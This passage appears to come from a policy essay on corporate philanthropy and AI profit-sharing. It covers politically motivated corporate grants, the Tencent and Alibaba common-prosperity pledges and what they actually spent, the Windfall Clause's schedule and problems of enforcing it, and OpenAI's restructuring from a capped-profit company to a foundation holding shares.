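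Much of this growth seems to come from higher profits. *Corporate Citizenship in Transition* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) attributes a 6% rise in giving in 2024, after inflation, to strong profits and stock market gains. As a share of profit, giving has fallen since the early 2000s. Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts it at 1.03% of pre-tax profit in 2023, near the bottom of its historical range of 1% to 2%. Profits have kept growing, so the share was probably still close to 1% in 2025. At that rate, an AI developer with $100 billion in pre-tax profit would give away $1 billion.

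The government pays for part of these gifts through tax deductions. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so a deductible gift of $1 million saves a company $210,000 in tax and costs its shareholders $790,000. Until the end of 2025, companies could deduct gifts worth up to 10% of taxable income, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Outlook for Corporate Citizenship and Philanthropy* (2026). American companies as a group were giving about a tenth of that limit.

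Since the start of 2026, a US company has been able to deduct only the part of its giving that exceeds 1% of taxable income, and the 10% limit still applies. A company with $1 billion of taxable income that gives the usual 1%, or $10 million, now gets no deduction. If it gives $30 million, it can deduct $20 million and save $4.2 million in tax, so each dollar beyond the first 1% still costs it only 79 cents.

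Companies give products as well as cash. Giving USA notes, for example, that drug companies' foundations give medicine to patients. Gifts like these can cost the giver much less than their stated value. If an AI developer spends $300,000 running a model for a school, and that access would sell for $1 million, it can announce a $1 million gift. It gives up more than the $300,000 only if the school would otherwise have paid for access.

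### Grants to politicians' districts

In 2010 Walmart's foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman, in his district. Baca sat on the House committee that oversees finance, and Walmart was lobbying over the card fees that Visa and Mastercard charge shops. The grant alone proves little, because Walmart supports a great many charities. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) cites the case and looks for a pattern in grants made from 1998 to 2014 by 324 foundations linked to America's largest companies.

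The economists began with the foundations' tax returns, which list every grant above $4,000 (later $5,000). They matched the recipients' names and towns to an official register of non-profits to place each recipient in a congressional district. Companies also have to disclose which issues they lobby on. For each two-year Congress, the economists identified the issue a company spent most on and the House committees that deal with it. They counted how many of the company's top issues each representative's committees covered.

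The economists compared each company's giving to the same district over time, as representatives joined and left committees. They also accounted for changes in the district that affected every company's giving, and for changes in each company's overall giving. Comparing different districts would have been misleading. Bank of America, for example, gives to charities in New York because many of its employees live there, and New York's representatives may seek seats on the finance committee because banking matters to their voters.

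A company's foundation gave more to a district when its representative sat on committees that handled more issues relevant to the company. When the number of these issues rose by 1%, the foundation's grants to the district rose by 0.040%, and contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), the fund through which it supports candidates, rose by 0.637%.

Other evidence points to political motives. When a legislator left Congress, grants to the district and PAC contributions both fell and later recovered. A non-profit with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar non-profit without one. Foundations were more likely to give to these non-profits when the member sat on a committee that their company lobbied.

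To estimate how much charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all PAC money is political and that politically motivated charity responds to committee seats just as strongly. If *s* is the political share of charity, and the rest does not respond at all, then

0.040 = *s* × 0.637,

which makes *s* about 6.3%. Companies gave about $18 billion in 2014, so roughly $1.1 billion of it would have been political. That was 2.5 times what their PACs gave to candidates in a year and 35% of all spending on federal lobbying. Such a small share of charity can exceed all PAC contributions because companies give so much more to charity. The average foundation gave $21,360 to charities in each district per Congress, compared with $509 from the company's PAC to its representative.

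The 6.3% is a rough estimate. Statistical uncertainty in the 0.040 alone means the share could be between about 2% and 11%. If a relevant committee seat raises the value of PAC contributions twice as much as it raises the value of charity, the share doubles to 12.6%. Bertrand and colleagues had estimated the share at 7.1% in a 2018 working paper.

The economists also applied the estimate to all corporate giving, although foundations made less than a third of it. Companies do not have to disclose who receives their direct gifts, so they may prefer to make politically sensitive gifts directly. The method also detects only gifts that respond to committee seats, so it does not count as political any giving across the whole country meant to improve a company's standing with officials in general.

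Close elections had no detectable effect on grants, but they seemed to affect PAC contributions. Perhaps companies use charity to stay on good terms with whoever holds a seat, and campaign money to influence who wins it. But safe and contested districts differ in many other ways, so Bertrand and colleagues treat this result with caution.

Legislators' committee seats most affected grants for education and human services, and had no clear effect on grants for health, the environment and the arts. Human services include job training, so an AI developer with political motives might well pay to retrain displaced workers. But it would have reason to favour the districts of legislators who matter to it over the districts that had lost the most jobs.

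A political gift can help the charity that receives it and still harm the public overall. If a $20,000 grant helps a company obtain a weaker pollution rule, the damage could be far greater than $20,000. Taxpayers may also subsidise the grant, because companies can deduct charitable gifts but not lobbying or campaign contributions.

Bertrand and colleagues did not measure what companies received in return for their grants. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a later study of federal regulation, found that non-profits were more likely to comment on a proposed rule shortly after receiving money from a company that had also commented on it. Their comments resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's grantees had commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's own comments. The grantees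 may have agreed with their donors anyway, but a regulator who did not know about the grants could have mistaken their comments for independent support.

### China's common prosperity pledges

Chinese technology companies faced a much broader threat. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its dominance of online shopping. Caixin Global (2021), a Chinese business news service, reported that by August the regulatory campaign had spread from e-commerce and antitrust to data security and online content. That month, President Xi Jinping made "common prosperity", a policy of reducing inequality, a central economic goal. The government's outline of the policy included redistribution.

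Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, made its first pledge nine days after Alibaba's fine. It made its second pledge a day after Xi's announcement, according to the South China Morning Post. Alibaba followed with a pledge in early September.

| | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 50 billion yuan in April 2021 and another 50 billion in August | 100 billion yuan in September 2021 |
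| Deadline | None | 2025 |
| Main purposes | Science, education, health care, rural development, higher incomes for the poor | Technology, small businesses, jobs, rural development, gig workers, vulnerable groups |
| Who runs it | A new unit within Tencent | A permanent body set up by Alibaba |

Alibaba's pledge equalled about 70% of its profit in the year to March 2021, although the company planned to spread the spending over several years. The journalist Jane Zhang described it as the biggest single corporate pledge made in response to the government's call. Tencent promised only that its second 50 billion yuan would be "long-term and constant" (China Daily, 2021).

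Both companies kept control of the money, whereas the American record companies had handed theirs to an independent trustee. Tencent put one of its own vice-presidents, the former head of Tencent News, in charge of the new unit, which Mobile World Live calls the Sustainable Social Value Organisation. But the government strongly influenced the money's purposes. Tencent (2021) described the fields it had chosen as priorities under China's "new development pattern", an official economic strategy.

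Much of Alibaba's plan would also have helped its own business. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Jumps on ‘Common Prosperity’ Bandwagon With $15.5 Billion Pledge* (2021) lists digital infrastructure for poorer regions, lower costs for small businesses and better benefits for gig workers. Digital infrastructure brings Alibaba more shoppers, small businesses sell through its sites, and gig workers deliver its meals. Lower fees for Alibaba's merchants would be price cuts, and better benefits for its couriers would be a form of pay, so neither would count as social spending.

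China Daily's *Alibaba invests 100b yuan to promote common prosperity* (2021) reports that Alibaba set aside 20 billion yuan of the pledge for a "common prosperity development fund". According to MarketBeat (2021), this money was for reducing inequality in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province. The announcement did not make clear how much of the remaining 80 billion yuan Alibaba would give away.

The timing strongly suggests that the companies were trying to protect themselves. *Alibaba CEO defends company's $15.5 billion donation to China's 'common prosperity' drive* (Gordon, 2021) describes the pledges by Alibaba's rivals as a way to show support for Xi and improve their image during the crackdown. But the pledges did not exempt the companies from regulation. Twelve days after Tencent's second pledge, the government limited children to about three hours of online games a week. It is impossible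 to know whether the pledges spared the companies something worse, such as a special tax or a forced break-up.

### What Tencent and Alibaba spent

Tencent publishes the yearly cost of its social value and common prosperity programmes:

| Year | Programme costs | Pre-tax profit | Costs as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.7 billion yuan | 248 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 5.8 billion yuan | 210 billion yuan | 2.7% |
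| 2023 | 3.8 billion yuan | 161 billion yuan | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 2.6 billion yuan | 241 billion yuan | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 2.6 billion yuan | 277 billion yuan | 0.9% |

The programme costs reported in Tencent's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), its report for 2023, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) add up to 15.4 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion), or 15% of the pledge. By 2025 Tencent was spending about the same share of its profit on these programmes as American companies typically give to charity.

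The true total may be higher, because the published costs consist mainly of donations and expenses and may leave out money that Tencent invested in assets or other companies for a social purpose. Tencent also reports its total donations, which were 2.05 billion yuan in 2021, 2.95 billion in 2023 and 2.26 billion in 2025. Adding these to the programme costs would probably count some money twice. These figures are not evidence of a large, lasting increase in giving either.

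Tencent's pledge has no deadline, so the company has not broken it. At its 2025 rate of spending, Tencent would need another 33 years to use up the rest of the money.

Spending fell as the political pressure eased. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said that the campaign to correct the financial businesses of 14 internet companies was basically complete. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including the founders of Alibaba and Tencent, in a public show of support for private business. Tencent's programme costs fell by 55% between 2022 and 2024, while its adjusted profit, which leaves out most gains and losses on investments, nearly doubled. This is roughly what we would expect if Tencent gave mainly to protect itself, though part of the decline may have come from the end of start-up costs for new programmes, which could have raised the 2022 peak.

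Tencent had enough money to spend faster on the programmes it had pledged to fund. In 2025 it spent 80.0 billion Hong Kong dollars (about 74 billion yuan) buying back its own shares, compared with 2.6 billion Hong Kong dollars in 2021. Its income tax expense for 2025 was 47.4 billion yuan, three times what it had spent on the pledged programmes in five years. If the Chinese government mainly wanted to raise money for the poor, a modest increase in corporate tax would probably have raised more.

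Alibaba's spending is harder to trace than Tencent's. Its deadline for spending 100 billion yuan passed at the end of 2025 without a widely reported account of how much it had spent, or how much had gone to its own merchants, couriers and technology. Tencent's promise was weaker because it set no deadline, but outsiders can measure its progress from the costs it has published.

### Why the two kinds of pressure produced different gifts

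The politically motivated giving that Bertrand and colleagues detected equals about 0.06% of pre-tax profit, if it is 6.3% of corporate charity and charity is 1% of pre-tax profit. A member of Congress usually has one vote on a committee and can help a company with only a few issues. A modest grant to a local school may be enough to earn that legislator's goodwill, and a much larger one might attract attention.

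Chinese officials could block a share sale, impose a huge fine or restrict a company's main product, so Alibaba and Tencent had far more reason to please them. Even so, the pressure produced much less spending than the pledges suggested. If Tencent would have spent 1% of its pre-tax profit on these programmes anyway, its additional spending in 2022 and 2023 was about 5.8 billion yuan, or 6% of the 100 billion yuan it pledged. The 1% is a guess based on American companies, but any plausible figure would leave the increase far below the pledge.

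A pledge can satisfy a government long before the company pays. Alibaba and Tencent publicly supported Xi's policy the day they announced their pledges, and that support may have been most of what officials wanted. After that, nobody outside the government had much power to make the companies pay. Unlike the American musicians' union, the villages and patients who were supposed to benefit had no contract to enforce.

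Neither case had much of a free-rider problem. An American company that supports a charity in a legislator's district can take the credit itself, and its rivals gain little from the gift. In China, officials could see which companies had pledged and treat companies accordingly. A fund to reduce public anger at the whole American AI industry would also benefit companies that gave nothing.

### Alibaba, Tencent and the profits from AI

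Alibaba and Tencent have since become two of China's leading AI developers, with the Qwen and HY models. Their 2021 pledges were for fixed sums, so higher profits from AI would not increase what they owe. The dockworkers' fund likewise did not grow when containers made the ports far more productive.

In Tencent's 2025 annual report, the chairman, Ma Huateng, wrote of using AI to create long-term value "for a more sustainable future for all", but he did not promise the public any share of the profits. He said Tencent's established businesses were paying for its growing investment in AI. The achievements he listed for the year included support for more than 430 scientists and 530 million "philanthropic acts" by users. Tencent's capital spending that year, much of it on computing equipment, was 79.2 billion yuan, about 31 times what it spent on its social value and common prosperity programmes.

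Alibaba's largest AI commitment is an investment in its own business. In February 2025, the company said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing infrastructure over three years, nearly four times its common prosperity pledge. It also lets people download many of its Qwen models for free. This can save users a lot of money, but it also attracts customers to Alibaba's cloud services and provides no income to people who lose their jobs.

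## The Windfall Clause: a promise made before the profits exist

Tencent and Alibaba were already rich when they made their pledges, and no contract made the pledges enforceable. Under the Windfall Clause, an AI developer would instead sign a binding contract while enormous profits were still a remote possibility. The contract would set what the developer owed if those profits came.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Shareholders would receive a company's profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole would receive the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues turned this into a detailed proposal in a 2020 report. They defined a windfall as a profit, before income tax, of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. No company has ever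 made that much, and they thought only transformative AI was likely to produce it.

### The schedule

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax, so a company that earns more always keeps more. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration and expected others to improve on them. The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. Its purpose is partly legal, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

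In the main example of the Windfall Clause, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company gives nothing from the first $268 billion. It gives 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, about 9.8% of its profit.

A company deciding whether to sign in 2019 would have put a far lower price on the promise. Suppose it had a 1% chance of reaching that profit by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. O'Keefe and colleagues discounted these payments at 10% a year, which made the whole stream worth $64.9 billion in 2019. A 1% chance of owing that much costs $649 million. (They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives $1.08 billion.)

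*The Windfall Clause* compares the $649 million cost of the entire promise with the $414 million, in 2010 dollars, that the drug company Gilead Sciences gave in 2015, when it was the largest corporate donor of cash. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it was, because Gilead gave its money in a single year.

### Who would owe anything now

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their proposal, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the second bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product in 2018 and would have owed nothing under the clause.

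Four of the largest technology companies have since crossed the first threshold. Gross world product was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the 1% rate would have started at $117 billion in profit. According to their annual reports, Alphabet earned about $159 billion before tax that year, Nvidia $141 billion (in the year to January 2026), Apple $133 billion and Microsoft $124 billion. Alphabet would have owed roughly $420 million, Nvidia $240 million, Apple $160 million and Microsoft $70 million. Microsoft's payment would have been less than a tenth of the $0.8 billion a year it has already promised to schools, colleges and charities. Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI would have owed nothing.

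The 20% rate would have started at $1.17 trillion, more than seven times Alphabet's profit. A developer could become very valuable without its profit approaching that level. The $145 billion payout in 2032 that would justify Anthropic's $1.5 trillion price would require a pre-tax profit of around $184 billion. If world product grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the first threshold will be about $165 billion by then. Anthropic would owe 1% of the profit above that threshold, or about $190 million, which is about 0.1% of its total profit.

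The main weakness that the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* identifies is that the clause takes effect only after one company has become richer than any in history. By then, the company may be powerful enough to overturn the contract or ignore it, or governments may already have broken it up. The essay points out that the government dismantled the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, even though its revenue at its height was only about 0.4% of world product.

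However, the essay understates the donation tenfold. It says that a company with profits equal to 10% of world product would give away about 1.81% of those profits. Under the clause's schedule, the company would give 1.81% of *world product*, which is 18.1% of its profits. In an economy the size of 2025's, that would be $2.1 trillion a year, or about $260 for every person alive.

The correction doesn't affect the essay's case for acting earlier. The essay recommends giving more people a financial stake in AI companies, sharing computing power internationally, and steering AI towards uses such as education and health care. A stake in a company pays its owner at any level of profit, including the $184 billion at which the schedule yields almost nothing. It also creates shareholders who will object if the company tries to exclude them. But giving people stakes early costs a company more at the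 start, and O'Keefe and colleagues chose a high threshold largely so that companies would be willing to sign.

### Would a shared windfall make companies more careful?

Companies might also want the clause for their own safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each company has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster in which every company gets nothing.

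If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much companies mind losing. At 0 they are just as happy for a rival to win, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety is

lead / *e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where the lead is the gap in capability between the best company and the next. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. It cannot afford to be more careful because its rival would cut corners to overtake it.

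Now let every company pledge a share τ of the prize to good causes. A second number, *d*, measures how much less the companies value a donation than the profit itself, from 0 (just as good) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The winner's prize falls to 1 − τ*d*, and the enmity that matters for the race falls to

*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

If the companies pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.29 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.41. Both do better because the higher chance that the world survives is worth more to them than the share they give up. A pledge of 68% would remove the danger.

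Bova and colleagues found that companies often gain by joining. In a typical race between two companies that don't yet know who is ahead, both benefit from pledging the entire windfall if *d* is at most about 0.4. More rivals or greater enmity make the race more dangerous and the clause more attractive. Companies that already know their positions are often even more willing to join. But a leader so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway gains nothing from the clause and gives up part of its prize.

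These results depend on pledges much bigger than the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. In the example above, their 9.8% pledge would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. The model also assumes that the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed, which removes the free-rider problem but lets a single company block the agreement. It assumes that a disaster would hurt all companies equally, and that no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

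Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause during a race. The winner would be tempted to abandon it afterwards, when it has its profits and the danger has passed. In the example with half the prize pledged, the winner would then have 1 if it broke its promise and 0.85 if it kept it. The model gives companies a reason to make the promise, but it doesn't solve the problem of holding the winner to it.

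### Who would distribute the money

O'Keefe and colleagues outlined several ways of spending a windfall without choosing one, such as having experts make grants wherever the money would do the most good, or setting up a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. If the trust divided $488 billion a year among the roughly 10 billion people expected in 2060, each would get about $49 a year.

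They also described the clause as "unemployability insurance" for people whose jobs AI takes, but these aims conflict. A clerk who has lost a $40,000 salary needs far more than $49. Grant-makers looking for the most good per dollar would probably spend the money on something like malaria prevention in poor countries, which may well be the best use of it but would not compensate the clerk.

Some critics worry that the company's own managers would control the money the clause sets aside. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, gives the example of a chief executive who owns 10% of a company that makes a $100 billion profit. Without the clause, her shares entitle her to $10 billion. If the clause takes half the profit, her share falls to $5 billion, but she may be able to direct another $50 billion to causes she likes, including political ones. This gives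 her more reason to race to develop AI, and it does the same for rivals who dislike her politics.

A commenter replied that the 2020 sketches all give an outside body control of the money. Larks answered that managers would probably have a lot of influence over how that body was set up. If he is right, the safety benefit in Bova and colleagues' model could vanish. It does so completely if the winner values directing the donations as much as keeping the profits, and the losers resent the donations as much as they would have resented the profits. Larks's best remedy is for all companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance.

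### Whether directors could lawfully sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the business judgment rule would protect directors who signed the clause early. They compare the clause to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg options on 120 million shares at six cents each. He made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, far more than the whole company was worth in 2005. But the options were worth little when Facebook granted them, so nobody regards the grant as unlawful.

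The analogy to stock options works for timing but less well for purpose. Options pay people for work and reward them for raising the value of everyone's shares, whereas a gift has to be justified by vaguer benefits such as goodwill. Delaware courts also ask whether a gift's size is reasonable. In the one Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on the size limit, the court allowed a museum donation worth somewhere between 7% and 17% of a company's net income. The clause's schedule exceeds that range at the highest profits. Their argument also requires the windfall to be unlikely at signing, which is harder to argue for a company already worth $1.5 trillion.

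Two other points of law help the clause. Shareholders would probably have only about three years from the signing to challenge it, so they could not wait to see whether the profits came. American courts are also more willing to enforce a pledge to a charity than a promise of a gift to an individual, although some states, including California and New York, enforce such a pledge only if someone has acted on it.

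### Ways out of the promise

A company could try to move its profits to a subsidiary or another country, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the worldwide profits of the parent and all its subsidiaries together. Paying the money out as dividends first would generally be illegal, since a company must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders. If the company sold the AI system to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

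Profit is still hard to measure, as Anthropic's $104 billion paper loss shows. A clause would need its own definition of profit, and the company's lawyers would have years to look for loopholes in it.

In a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe later published as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (Cullen, 2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with an $11 trillion profit might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause, while those drafting it today might have $10 million. He doubted that courts had ever dealt with such a mismatch. His figures fit Bostrom's version of the clause, which takes all profit above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, the company would owe about $2 trillion in an economy the size of 2025's, which is still an enormous incentive to escape. But as one reader replied, more lawyers add little beyond some point. O'Keefe suggested making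 the company pay the other side's legal fees and choosing one or a few recipients with the means to sue.

Even a recipient who wins in court might not get much. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a developer that breaks the contract shortly before the windfall, for instance by selling its technology cheaply to an outsider. English courts award damages only for losses that both sides could have expected, and disregard any that are only "remote speculation". A judge who doubts that any company will soon earn 1% of world product might award almost nothing. The court could instead order the developer to carry out the contract, but it will usually refuse if money would be an adequate remedy, or if the order would force the developer to break a deal with an innocent buyer.

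A developer may therefore save money by breaking the promise. If it expects to owe $488 billion and thinks there is a 30% chance that a court will make it pay in full, its expected bill for defaulting is $146 billion plus legal fees. The problem is worst before the profits arrive, because once a company has reported a windfall, the schedule fixes the amount it owes and the recipient can sue for that amount.

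One suggestion in the analysis is to let a panel of experts set the damages, though a developer would want sceptics on the panel. A clause stating that a windfall is a realistic prospect might also help, but a court could strike it out as a penalty. The most promising suggestion is to pledge shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that the recipient cannot buy elsewhere.

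### Why not tax the windfall?

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and may be harder to avoid. But they argue that the clause needs the agreement of a few companies instead of a political majority, and that it can send money abroad. A tax on an American company would mostly benefit Americans, while AI may displace workers everywhere. Bostrom's later paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* raises the possibility of a tax version, an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion.

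Companies could also use the clause to pre-empt government action. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that a private contract cannot stop a government from taxing the windfall, but they tell companies that signing should lower the risk of heavy taxes or expropriation.

*The Windfall Clause* offers an unusual precedent for this motive. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars to spend on social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

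### No known signatories

No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had backed such a promise with a legally binding trust. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, and O'Keefe had an OpenAI email address when it came out. But the company had already chosen a different promise, a cap on its investors' returns.

Investors are one likely obstacle. In a comment on O'Keefe's online summary, *FHI Report*, Larks considered a project that returns 20% before tax. After a 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment, the return is 5%, too little for most investors to take the risk. (At the schedule's 20% rate, it would be 11%.) They would rather fund a rival that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed exempting new shares from the clause, but Larks pointed out that a start-up could then sell enough new shares to shrink the original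 ones, the only ones bound by the promise, to 1% of the company.

Signing has also become much more expensive. Suppose a developer now gives itself a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in ten years. Discounted in the usual way, the promise would cost it about $207 billion today, nearly 200 times the $1.08 billion in the 2019 example.

In reply to Larks, O'Keefe wrote that the best option was probably for a company to issue a special class of shares when it signs the clause and place them in a trust. The shares would rank behind all others and be worth little at first. The trust would own its claim on the windfall before the company had any reason to regret the promise.

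## OpenAI: from a cap on profits to a foundation with shares

OpenAI never signed a Windfall Clause, but in 2019 it made a promise with a similar aim. Its investors could earn only a limited return, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, before OpenAI had made a profit, it dropped the limit and gave the nonprofit a large block of shares instead. The shares made the nonprofit the richest charity in the United States on paper, though it has given away very little of that wealth so far.

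### How the cap worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits everyone. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a company that outsiders could invest in, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI capped the returns of each investor and employee at a negotiated level, and the nonprofit owned everything above the caps. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected later caps to be lower.

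TechCrunch calculated that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. The investor would keep all of an $800 million return but only $1 billion of a $3 billion return, with the other $2 billion going to the nonprofit. An investment has to grow by 58% a year to reach 100 times its starting value in ten years, so the first investors gave up only returns that almost no one gets.

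Less is known about the later caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round, and OpenAI said that later investors would have different limits. The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would be about six times as high after ten years, so the company would have to grow faster than the cap before the nonprofit received anything.

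One advantage of the 2019 structure over the Windfall Clause was that the beneficiary already existed and controlled the company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. But the nonprofit's control was also a weakness, because its board could agree to trade the right to future profits for something else. OpenAI had warned from the start that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

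### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Investors had a strong reason to object to the cap once enormous profits seemed possible. People who buy shares in a company that loses billions of dollars are paying mainly for the small chance of a huge success, and a cap would limit their returns in that case. They also had bargaining power, because OpenAI kept needing more cash. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if the company did not free itself from the nonprofit by certain deadlines. Sam Altman gave a different reason for ending the cap. He said it had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate.

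This is the commitment problem, and the pressure comes from new investors. A company that has to raise money every year or two must persuade each new group of them to accept its old promises.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the company. The nonprofit would have become an ordinary charity with a stake in the company that newspapers valued at about $30 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, could have sued to stop the plan. More than 60 organisations formed a coalition to press for the public's interests. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but still planned to remove the cap.

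The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, compares the final terms with the earlier ones. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that gives it the right to more shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years (about 17% a year over the full period). OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

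Most of the concessions concern control and safety:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The foundation must approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of its main assets.
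- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year.

A later report by Not For Private Gain (2026) lists the agreement's conditions point by point, and none requires the foundation to spend a particular sum or to spend it by a particular date. The attorneys general could sue if the directors neglected their duties, so the public has someone to enforce the agreement, unlike the intended beneficiaries of Tencent's pledge. But the agreement covers how the foundation should supervise the company in much more detail than how quickly it should give money away.

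Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal, but considered it a loss for the public unless the shares and warrant were worth about as much as the rights the nonprofit gave up. It also raised the concern that the warrant would reward the foundation for OpenAI's rapid growth when its safety committee might need to slow the company down. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes a precedent that some critics preferred. When nonprofit health insurers in California became ordinary companies in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards.

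Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, also challenged the restructuring in court and sought $134 billion in damages, slightly more than the foundation's stake was worth. During the lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, looking for links to Musk. The case went to trial in spring 2026 but did not undo the restructuring. In September the foundation still had its shares and its powers, and the company had not amended its charter.

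### What the nonprofit gave up

The old terms would have paid the nonprofit more if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, and the new terms pay more in nearly every other case. A simple model shows where the line falls. Let *V* be everything the company will ever pay its owners, in today's money, and let *C* be the most that investors and staff could have received under their caps. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 report that the nonprofit owned about 2% of the company, so under the old terms it would have received

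0.02*V* or *V* − *C*, whichever is larger.

Under the new terms, the foundation receives 0.26*V*, plus whatever the warrant adds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation, in its tax filing, valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. If the shares it held were still 26% of the company, the company was worth about $539 billion. A right to shares that may never be issued cannot be worth more than the shares themselves, so the warrant must cover new shares equal to at least about 5% of the company ($26.8 billion divided by $539 billion). With new shares of exactly 5%, the foundation's stake would rise from 26% to 31/105, or 29.5%.

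OpenAI has not published its caps, so *C* is a guess. If investors had put in $50 billion, *C* would be $1 trillion at an average cap of 20 times their money and $4 trillion at an average cap of 80 times.

| Value of the company (*V*) | Old terms, caps of $1 trillion | Old terms, caps of $4 trillion | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
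| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $6 trillion | $3 trillion |

The last two rows assume that the warrant has paid out. The table leaves out any growth in the caps and any shares the company issues to new investors. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion with caps of $1 trillion, or about $5.7 trillion with caps of $4 trillion.

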